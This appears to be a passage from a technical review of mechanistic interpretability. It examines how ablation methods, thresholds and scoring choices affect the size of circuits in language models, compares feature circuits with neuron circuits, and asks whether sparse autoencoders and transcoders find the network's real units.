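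Other differences are harder to justify as differences of task. Wang and colleagues' circuit had a published faithfulness of 87%. The score rose when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole nodes, and the median was well over 100% when they used separate edges for each token position. Replacing activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating every position alike, and some combinations gave scores below 0%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gave a much higher score than averaging the logit differences first. An analyst who adds units until faithfulness reaches a target would stop at a different circuit size with each of these methods.

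They found similar effects in two other published circuits. One recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, and its accuracy was much lower under resampling than under mean ablation. This is partly because the baselines differ. Replacing all the model's activations with their averages leaves it correct about a third of the time. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport makes it always wrong, because those activations carry evidence for the wrong answer.

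These tests date from 2024, but newer circuits have the same problem. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way of training models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, and tests its circuits by resampling. Under mean ablation, one of its circuits for completing Python documentation still had an accuracy of 0.92, while another of the same nominal size had an accuracy of zero. The sensitivity seems to grow with the share of edges ablated, which weakens claims about size because the smallest circuits leave the most edges to ablate. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that zero-ablating whole nodes left their larger models with 35% to 90% accuracy on the copying task, while zero-ablating edges left at most 0.5%. Circuits extracted from one band of inputs also worked slightly better on that band under resampling, which might suggest specialised mechanisms, but the advantage vanished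 under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation.

### Choosing a threshold

The last step is to choose which of the ranked units to keep. Some analysts keep a fixed number of top-scoring units. Others keep every unit above a cut-off, or the smallest set that keeps the model's loss within a set limit. Arora and colleagues kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the output score, and found 257 of them when Llama answered a question about the capital of Texas. A different percentage would have given a different count.

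How much a circuit's size depends on the threshold can be evidence about the network. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) looks for the heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. It ranks heads by how selectively they do this, then ablates all those above a threshold. In the language model OLMo 1B, ablating two heads reduced the behaviour to its floor, and lowering the threshold to include more heads made no difference. In Pythia 1B, ablating three heads left about 6% of the original performance and ablating six left about 1%, but reaching the floor took eleven. The count of two is therefore fairly robust for OLMo, at least for this test, while Pythia's count could be anything from three to eleven. The difference in how the two models respond to ablating more heads is better evidence about them than either count, because the same rule produced both results.

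### Comparing circuits in a controlled setting

When tasks use ordinary language, it is hard to tell whether two circuits differ because of the analyst's rules or because the model combines several skills. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, avoided much of this difficulty by using artificial tasks in Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs. Their models had to predict the next tactic, a command that advances a proof. Four atomic tasks each used a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and of q. Five compositional tasks combined rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r". Random names and irrelevant premises made answers harder to memorise.

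They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters, some of them dense and others weight-sparse, meaning that training forced 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights to be zero. Reinforcement learning on the compositional tasks followed. From these models they extracted three kinds of graph:

- The core circuit contains MLP neurons and attention-output channels, chosen so that the model still predicts the right tactic when the other units are ablated.
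- The extended support graph comes from the same procedure but adds nodes for what each head and MLP layer reads and writes, and for queries, keys and values.
- The fixed-loss pruning graph also uses the wider set of nodes. It ranks them and keeps the smallest tested number that holds the loss within a budget.

Sheng and Fu first asked whether a dense model and a 75%-sparse model used the same parts. They took the top ten attention heads from each model and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. On problems that both models solved, the average overlap was 0.666, equivalent to eight shared heads out of ten. But each head's score was the number of selected connections passing through it, and many heads had equal scores. The software broke ties by the heads' order in a list, which favoured the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu kept the same graphs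 and scores but broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

The low figure does not prove that the models work differently either. Reordering the heads in a layer, like reordering neurons, does not change the network's function, so head 5 in one model need not correspond to head 5 in another. This problem affects comparisons of groups of connections less, because Sheng and Fu defined the groups by layer, component type and role in the atomic and compositional circuits. By this measure, the overlap was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by score. Other pairs of models overlapped more. For example, the overlap between the dense model and a 50%-sparse one was 0.326, against a random baseline of 0.186.

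The sizes of the graphs were much more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models whose supervised training before reinforcement learning used a curriculum that moved from atomic to mixed tasks, only atomic tasks, or only compositional tasks. In one of two training distributions, the core circuits for compositional tasks kept 51% of the available units after the curriculum, 72% after compositional training and 77% after atomic training. A second extraction changed these averages by less than one percentage point and didn't change their order. For the other two graphs, Sheng and Fu gave each head's query and key either one shared node or two separate nodes. This choice changed the share of nodes kept by at most 2.4 percentage points on average, and the order stayed the same. All these orderings also held in the second training distribution.

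This supports treating size as a measurement, since a purely arbitrary number would not come out the same twice. But some changes of rule altered the order. The curriculum models had the smallest core circuit, whereas the models with compositional training had the smallest pruning graph. When the loss budget tightened from 0.08 to 0.04, the curriculum models went from having the second-largest pruning graph to having the largest. This last change is weaker evidence, because only 30% of the extractions met the strictest budget and the rest used the best available candidate. The absolute sizes changed more, with the average pruning graph across all the models shrinking from 62,173 nodes to 40,566 as the budget loosened from 0.04 to 0.20.

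It is also unclear what some of these sizes measure. The models with atomic training solved only about 4% of the compositional problems, so their large circuits are hardly evidence that they solve such problems in a complicated way. A large circuit can also contain many nodes that can be removed together without changing accuracy. In a dense model's circuit for "(p and q) or r", ablating all 53,950 nodes that were absent from the atomic tasks' circuits left accuracy unchanged at 53.5%. In a 75%-sparse model, ablating 6,675 such nodes on another task cut accuracy from 99.5% to 40.5%, while accuracy on the atomic tasks stayed at 100%. The sparse model's extra nodes, though far fewer, clearly do something specific to combining rules.

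Changing the rules therefore usually changes a circuit's absolute size. Small changes, such as repeating the extraction or separating queries from keys, often preserve the ranking of circuits by size, provided that the rest of the procedure stays fixed and the sizes are not too close. In a further test on supervised models, Sheng and Fu ranked five levels of sparsity by graph size, which gives ten pairs. Separating queries from keys preserved the order of all ten pairs for the support graph and nine for the pruning graph. The exception was the pair at 25% and 90% sparsity, whose pruning graphs kept 20.7% and 18.5% of the nodes with shared queries and keys, but 17.3% and 17.4% with separate ones.

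## Are circuits of learned features smaller than circuits of neurons?

Many researchers turned to learned features partly because they expected them to give smaller circuits than neurons. The best-known evidence came from a benchmark on subject-verb agreement, where feature circuits seemed to be at least 15 times smaller. When other researchers counted a different kind of neuron on the same benchmark, the advantage disappeared. A later study of six other tasks found feature circuits ten times smaller than neuron circuits. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what researchers counted as a neuron and when they stopped adding units to a circuit, but some remains unexplained.

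### The original comparison

The benchmark tests whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural noun "managers" is closer to the verb. Marks and colleagues used four sentence patterns and paired every sentence with a copy whose subject was changed from singular to plural or the reverse. They scored units by IG, kept the units above a threshold, and replaced the rest with their averages.

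In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes recovered most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to recover half of it. Marks and colleagues later added results for Gemma-2-2B, where the corresponding figures were about 500 feature nodes and 50,000 neurons. Features also did better on completeness. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the model's performance, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

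Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any "basis-aligned direction", whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their dictionaries covered attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, and their neuron circuits used the coordinates of those vectors in place of the features. These coordinates are not a privileged basis, so the experiment compared learned directions with fairly arbitrary ones. It left out the hidden activations inside the MLP layers, which are what "neuron" usually means.

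The error terms also make the feature circuits look smaller than they are, because each error term counts as one node but has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M and 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. Marks and colleagues warn that error terms "cannot be fairly compared to neurons", and repeated the test without them. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs did limited harm. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the maximum faithfulness a feature circuit could reach.

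*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that, with this way of counting, a worse dictionary's circuits can reach the same faithfulness with fewer nodes, because the dictionary leaves more information in its error terms. In the extreme case, a dictionary that reconstructed nothing would leave every vector entirely in its error term, so a circuit with one error node per vector would be perfectly faithful without explaining anything.

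Feature circuits can be small even without error terms. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* left them out and used dictionaries at only four points in the residual stream. It trained a mask to select features jointly, instead of scoring them one at a time. One of its circuits for subject-verb agreement had 55 features, and ablating them reduced the full model's performance to chance. At any given size, the masks also gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients did. But a circuit of features at four points records which information the model needs there and leaves out the units that compute it in between, so its size is hard to compare with a count over every layer.

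The original counts also omit part of the network. Marks and colleagues tested only the last two thirds of each circuit, because early-layer units tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. They also had to accept much lower faithfulness to get circuits they could label by hand. Their annotated circuits for sentences with a relative clause have 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both have a faithfulness of only 0.21. Those nodes do make sense together. Some detect whether the subject is plural, others mark the end of the clause, and others promote the singular or plural form of the verb.

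Marks and colleagues also gave evidence for features that did not depend on circuit size. Their paid raters found features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learned to rely on gender, and its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and profession was only 24%. Ablating the 55 features that mattered most for gender raised the lowest accuracy to 63%, while ablating 55 neurons raised it to only 42%. These were again neurons in the wide sense.

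### Counting hidden activations instead

Arora and colleagues used the same benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B and built on the earlier study's code. They made circuits from the coordinates of four kinds of vector: the residual stream, attention outputs, MLP outputs, and MLP hidden activations, which are neurons in the usual sense. They also made circuits from SAE features for the first three. As in the earlier study, a feature circuit could include an error term as a single node.

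Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP-output coordinates, even though each MLP layer in this model has 14,336 hidden activations and only 4,096 output coordinates. Both sets of numbers describe the same layer, so the difference in circuit size comes entirely from where the analyst reads the layer.

Each output coordinate mixes all the neurons, so a mechanism that uses one neuron can appear to use thousands of output coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that hidden activations do better because they are a privileged basis, and the distribution of their IG scores fits this explanation. A few hidden activations had very high scores, so a circuit that starts with the highest-scoring units needs fewer of them to reach the same total effect. The high-scoring neurons were also spread across the network's layers, while the high-scoring output coordinates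 were nearly all in the last two.

With IG, feature circuits were somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. The remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which found circuits of about 200 neurons with nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the circuits of features from MLP outputs only slightly, so part of features' earlier advantage came from a scoring method that ranked neurons badly. Circuits of hidden activations also remained the smallest when the researchers found them without paired sentences or ablated units to zero instead of the average.

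This is good evidence that features have no advantage in size on this benchmark. If anything, the comparison favoured features, because a whole error vector counted as only one node in a feature circuit. In Gemma-2-2B, as in Llama, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates and close in size to feature circuits. Using a dictionary four times as large made little difference. Gemma-2-9B gave similar results.

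The figure of 200 covers only the MLP layers, because each test ablated one kind of vector and left the attention heads running. The same neuron can also be counted more than once, at different token positions. In a larger circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron that responds to plural subjects counts as three nodes. Some neurons in that circuit have an obvious role, including one that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others have automatically generated descriptions with no clear link to grammar, such as one about chemical production.

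Counting edges makes the circuit look much larger. Arora and colleagues ranked the up to 500,000 possible connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons by how much of the output passed through each. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is probably far more than the minimum. A set of 200 neurons has at most 19,900 connections, so if ablating nodes and ablating edges give similar results, keeping every connection among 200 well-chosen neurons should be more faithful with a fifth as many edges. The behaviour is sparse in neurons, but these neurons are densely connected. Ranking edges individually did not find a sparse set of connections.

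### From Dallas to Austin

A circuit of neurons can also reveal intermediate steps in a computation. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama trained to follow instructions for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Of the 257 neurons that passed the threshold, the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: Dallas, Texas, the idea of a state, the idea of a capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found matching groups in a different model using cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP layers.

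To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a chosen number. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the idea of a state. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a capital, but of another state. They then tried 50 similar questions, and in most of them, varying a single "say a capital" neuron was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

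These interventions show that the chosen neurons affect the answer in the ways their labels suggest, but not that the mechanism consists of 23 neurons. The researchers chose those 23 because their descriptions were meaningful, so we learn little about the other 234, and they had already excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that "there are still too many neurons" in a reasonably complete circuit for a person to interpret easily. They call for better automatic descriptions and a principled way of grouping neurons. Six groups may be the most useful description of this circuit, but that count depends on how people sorted the neurons.

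### Heads, neurons and features across six tasks

A circuit can be small and faithful but still be of little help in understanding a particular task. Li and Subramani therefore measured consistency (whether the same units matter from one prompt to the next) and specificity (whether ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than other tasks). They tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the Mary-and-John task, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They again defined a task's circuit as the units that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of its prompts.

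Circuits of components (attention heads and whole MLP layers) were consistent across prompts but not specific to a task. With IG scores, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neurons the difference was 29.4 points, but few neurons recurred between prompts. RelP scores gave a similar contrast, with differences of 5.4 points for components and 26.8 for neurons. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros did too.

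Li and Subramani also tested features in Gemma-2-2B, using dictionaries for the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. The features behaved much like neurons, except that the average feature circuit was about a tenth of the size:

| Unit | Units in the model | Average task circuit | Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
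| Components | 234 | about 23 | 91% to 100% | none |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 2,242 | 9.4% on average | 29.7% |
| Features | 425,984 | 226 | 17.3% on average | 28.3% |

The last column compares the effect of ablating a task's own circuit with the effect of ablating another task's circuit, as a share of the model's normal accuracy. Features were more consistent than neurons mostly because of addition, where the task circuit covered 41% of a prompt's features but only 4% of its neurons.

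The circuits with the fewest units contain the largest share of the network. Gemma-2-2B's component circuit for addition has about 24 units, but each is one of the model's 26 MLP layers, so together they contain about 92% of its neurons. This largely explains why component circuits are not specific to their tasks. Any two sets of 24 layers out of 26 must share at least 22, and a model without most of its MLP layers will do badly at almost anything. The problem is less extreme in other models, but in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks are MLP layers. The other three are attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task.

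Li and Subramani suggest that circuits may share components because models reuse general-purpose machinery, rather than because the method failed. Such machinery would be worth studying for its own sake. Coarse units can also be specific to a task. When they kept only the components that appeared in the circuit of every addition prompt, and then excluded those shared with another task, ablating the rest eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. However, this worked only for addition.

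A task circuit can omit the units that the model's answer depends on, whether it is built from neurons or features. For the Mary-and-John task, Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred across prompts, and Gemma's accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own top features, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

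The size of such a circuit is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a task. In Gemma-2-2B, the neuron circuit for the hard science questions has 173 neurons, and the one for questions about colours has 6,874. Yet the model answers all the colour questions correctly and only 57% of the science questions. A likelier explanation than difficulty is that the colour questions resemble each other more, so more of the same neurons pass the threshold each time.

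### When two scoring methods disagree

Changing the scoring method sometimes changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani used the same measure of overlap as Sheng and Fu. For components, the IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

The second figure is high partly because IG ranks MLP layers above most attention heads, and in some models the cut-off includes nearly all the MLP layers. RelP ranks the components differently. For the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2-2B, the IG circuit is 95% MLP layers, while the RelP circuit is 81% attention heads. An analyst's choice of method would therefore determine whether they concluded that the model does this task with MLP layers or with attention.

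Part of the disagreement could come from how Li and Subramani set up the two methods. They computed RelP's gradient on the altered prompt, which estimates the effect of restoring a unit, but averaged IG's gradient over a path between the two prompts. As the AND and OR gates showed, adding units and removing them can identify different parts of the same mechanism. IG did better in the ablations. Ablating a component circuit lowered accuracy more than ablating a random set of the same size and make-up, and the difference was 56% of the model's normal accuracy for IG and 11% for RelP. So although RelP succeeded with neurons in Llama, it is evidently not the better method for every kind of unit.

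The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.16, though most circuits for different tasks barely overlapped at all. Both methods found task-specific neuron circuits, but we can't conclude that either found the only set of neurons behind a behaviour.

### Parity or a ten-fold gap?

The three comparisons of features with neurons used different units and different rules for setting the size:

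| Study | Model and task | Feature circuit | Neuron circuit | What set the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, agreement | about 500 | about 50,000 coordinates of outputs and the residual stream | Half the model's performance |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, agreement | similar to the neuron circuit | about 200 hidden activations | Nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness |
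| Li and Subramani | Gemma-2-2B, six other tasks | 226 | 2,242 hidden activations | Top 10% for each prompt, if they recur in half the prompts |

The two studies of agreement are easy to reconcile. In Gemma-2-2B, Arora and colleagues found that switching from MLP outputs to hidden activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Dividing the earlier study's 50,000 neurons by 100 gives 500, the size of its feature circuit. The exact match is partly luck, because those 50,000 neurons included coordinates of the residual stream and attention outputs. But the effect of the choice of coordinates is large enough to account for the whole gap between 50,000 and 500.

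The ten-fold gap on the other six tasks is harder to interpret, because the cut-off largely determined it. For each prompt, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000. For features, they took the top 10% of those with a nonzero score. Only features whose activation differs between the two versions of a prompt get such a score. There were between 10,700 and 31,100 of these per prompt, so each feature circuit had between 1,070 and 3,110 features. The cut-off alone therefore made the neuron circuits 8 to 22 times larger, before the researchers checked which units recurred.

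Fewer features than neurons change between two prompts, mainly because training the dictionary penalises active features. This does not show that the model needs fewer features for the task. The damage from ablation is better evidence, because the cut-off does not fix it. At every cut-off from 1% to 30%, Li and Subramani found that ablating a feature circuit did about as much damage as ablating a neuron circuit with ten times as many units.

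How much this proves depends on whether damage keeps increasing with circuit size. If it does, equal damage at every cut-off means that it takes far fewer features than neurons to have the same effect. If the damage has levelled off, an analyst might be able to remove many of the 2,242 neurons without changing the result. At a 1% cut-off, the average neuron circuit in Gemma-2-2B has only about 300 neurons, not many more than the 226 features at 10%. Matching circuits by damage instead of by percentage would give the clearest comparison.

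If features do have a real advantage on these tasks, the dictionaries' location in the network could explain it. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of features and neurons were about the same size when the features came from MLP outputs, which describe what a single layer adds. Li and Subramani used features from the residual stream, which accumulates the work of every earlier head and MLP layer. Ablating one of those features can remove information written by dozens of neurons and several heads, so a circuit may need fewer of them. The gap would then be real, but it would reflect where the features were taken from as well as the difference between features and neurons.

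The scoring method is another possible cause. Li and Subramani reported these sizes for IG, which also gave features a small advantage over neurons in Llama. Their version of IG moves the whole input between the two prompts, while the one used for Llama moves individual activations. RelP gave them similar results for consistency, damage and specificity, but its circuits could still differ in size. Li and Subramani also combined each unit's scores across token positions and counted it once, so their 2,242 neurons are all distinct, while the 200 nodes in Llama can include the same neuron several times.

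Error terms cannot explain the disagreement, because correcting for them would make it larger. In the Llama experiments, an error node could carry a lot of information into a feature circuit but counted as only one unit, so a fairer count would make those feature circuits bigger. Li and Subramani kept every error term fixed at its original value while they ablated features. Their dictionaries left as much as 53% of the variance unexplained in one layer, and any information about the task in that part survived the ablation. Ablating features still did as much damage as ablating neurons.

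The tasks may also differ in how varied the information they require is. Agreement depends on one grammatical property with two values, which a few neurons may be enough to carry. Addition and science questions draw on more varied information, which a dictionary might separate better than neurons do. Li and Subramani tested their circuits only by removing them, which does not measure how many neurons or features would be enough to do addition alone. It will be unclear how much of the ten-fold gap is due to the features themselves until someone traces both kinds of circuit at many sizes on the same tasks, with dictionaries for both MLP outputs and the residual stream.

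## Does a learned dictionary find the network's units or add its own?

A small circuit of features is evidence of a simple mechanism only if the network uses those features, and SAE training does not check whether it does. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the core of the training loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector x, and S is the penalty on the feature strengths f, weighted by a constant λ. (A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.) Neither the error nor the penalty depends on what later layers do with x, so an SAE can score well with features that correspond to nothing the network computes with.

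### Splitting and absorption

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose it represents them separately, and that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions b and s, each of length 1. A blue square then produces x = b + s. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, reconstructs x with two features at strength 1. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, uses one feature, the direction (b + s)/√2 at strength √2. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if S is the sum of the strengths, the penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, even though "blue square" is not a unit of this network.

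Enlarging the dictionary from six features to nine also replaces the "blue" feature with "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle", which researchers call feature splitting. A behaviour that depends only on blue has a one-node circuit in the small dictionary. In the large one, the circuit still has one node on any single prompt, but three across a task that includes every shape.

In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the network represents "lion" as l + n, where l means "starts with L" and n carries the meaning. As with the blue square, training for sparsity favors a single "lion" feature along l + n over two active features. The L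 feature then doesn't activate on "lion" but still activates on "lamp". An analyst who ablated the L feature would find that the model could still spell "lion". They might conclude that the model has a special mechanism for that word, even though the network in this example handles both words in the same way.

### Changing the size or the seed

Leask and colleagues tested for these effects with eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, a procedure they call stitching. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. Features without a close match in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the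 smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest feature in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

Larger dictionaries therefore contain new information, but some of their features are combinations of simpler ones. To look for these combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four of its own 2,304 features. For example, it split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

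The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so most features are probably not just sums of simpler ones. Even if a direction is a sum of others, the network could still use it. The decomposition shows that "Einstein" can be broken down, but not whether some part of GPT-2 responds to Einstein in particular.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs of the same size on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired up the features of two SAEs as well as possible, and counted a pair as shared if the directions that detect the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and so did the directions that write them. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features, and SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose compared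 nine of these smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it. If large dictionaries were converging on the network's true list of features, we would expect the overlap to grow with dictionary size. Some of the unmatched features also had clear, accurate descriptions. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model really uses. If so, two analysts could study the same behaviour in the same model and report circuits with mostly different nodes.

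### Features in a random network

A feature with a clear description can come from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to judge which highlighted words had activated the feature. In the larger models, the descriptions were often about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. In a control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared, accuracy fell to roughly chance.

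One explanation Heap and colleagues suggest is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and that random layers largely preserve this structure. An SAE can then find a "lion" feature simply because the input contained the word "lion". Their other measurements fit this explanation. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random networks they continued to respond to one word or a few. The experiment means that a readable label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, but given this difference, it does not imply that features from trained networks are artefacts.

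### Stable features and recurring subspaces

Reproducibility is a better test. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features and a different seed, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% did. They found that 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. This is much more agreement than 30% overlap, partly because the dictionaries were an eighth of the size and the matching rule ignored the directions that detect features. When they repeated the test on a GPT-2 with random weights, hardly any features were stable, although many still had accurate descriptions.

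Stable features also contribute more to the model's predictions. Removing some stable features from the SAE's reconstruction hurt GPT-2's next-word predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features are active only about 2.4 times as often, so frequency alone does not explain the difference. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation.

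This is a good reply to the claim that dictionaries are mostly arbitrary, but a feature can be stable and important without being one of the network's units. In the example of colours and shapes, the loss favours "blue square" whatever the seed, so every SAE might learn it. Removing it would also harm the model, because it carries the information about both colour and shape.

The individual directions of the unstable features rarely recurred, but different SAEs' unstable features spanned a similar space. The main directions among one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for another's unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, made from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a typical direction in the plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs. A plane has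 only two independent directions, so many different sets of features describe it about equally well.

In such a case, the plane is a better candidate for a fact about the network than any of the 20 features, just as the five planes in the modular-addition network were better candidates than the axes within them. The count also falls from 20 features to two dimensions. But the actual subspace in GPT-2 is much less informative than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable features effectively fill about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, or more than 450. A random vector would have about 60% of its squared length in a subspace that large, so we learn little about a feature from knowing that it lies there. The researchers also accept that some unstable features may have other causes.

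### From transcoders to attribution graphs

SAEs describe activations, but a circuit also includes the computation that connects them. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) explains that this computation is hard to trace through an MLP layer because each SAE feature typically involves a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the layer with a few active features that predict the layer's output from its input. An analyst can then trace the influence of one transcoder feature on another without going through the neurons.

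Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLP layers of the research model with its largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

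For a closer match, they build a separate replacement model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors and freeze the attention weights and normalisation at their original values, so that the replacement gives exactly the model's output on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. Each edge's value is the strength of the source feature multiplied by a fixed weight, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. For one prompt, the graph had between 27 and 236 nodes depending on how much they pruned, and they describe their usual pruning setting as arbitrary.

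Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from neurons, setting every activation below a threshold to zero. Transcoders did substantially better on all their measures, including reconstruction and interpretability. But thresholding is a weak way to build a neuron circuit because it chooses neurons by how active they are, whereas Arora and colleagues got their small circuits by ranking neurons by their contribution to the answer. The comparison therefore does not show that transcoder circuits are smaller than the best neuron circuits.

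### Can a shorter graph hide a step?

Paths in a graph are shorter when features can write to several layers. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input tokens to the output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with an ordinary transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues show why with the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With ordinary transcoders, the graph contains a path of length seven made up of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces them with features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

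This may well be the better description. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a layer may have to amplify earlier information to keep it from being drowned out. Seven Copenhagen features would then be one fact that the model keeps amplifying, which few people would call seven steps of reasoning. But the ordinary transcoders also show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, an interaction that the shorter cross-layer graph leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does this, that graph is unfaithful to it.

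The training penalty can even favour a transcoder that leaves out a real step. Suppose layer 5 of a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas", and layer 10 turns "Texas" into "Austin". A faithful transcoder would have one feature that writes "Texas" in layer 5 and another that detects "Texas" and writes "Austin" in layer 10. A single Dallas feature could instead write "Texas" to layer 5 and "Austin" to layer 10. Both versions give the right output at both layers.

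The penalty on a feature depends on its strength multiplied by the combined length of its outputs. If each output has length 1 and each feature has strength 1, the two faithful features have lengths of 1 each, for a total of 2. The shortcut produces both outputs, so its combined length is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The actual penalty levels off for strong features, which brings the ratio closer to two to one. The shortcut therefore has a smaller penalty, and its graph goes from Dallas to Austin with no step in between.

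The shortcut needs a separate feature for every Texan city, while one Texas feature would serve them all. The loss penalizes active features, not dictionary entries, so this disadvantage matters only if entries are scarce. The shortcut is not inevitable, since Lindsey and colleagues found a separate group of Texas features when they traced the Dallas question with a cross-layer transcoder.

An intervention can distinguish the two versions. If an analyst replaces "Texas" with "California" between layers 5 and 10, the original model should answer "Sacramento", while the shortcut still gives "Austin". Ameisen and colleagues ran many similar tests, changing activations in both the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.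 Ordinary transcoders scored similarly on direction, so by this measure the shorter paths did not make the replacement less faithful.

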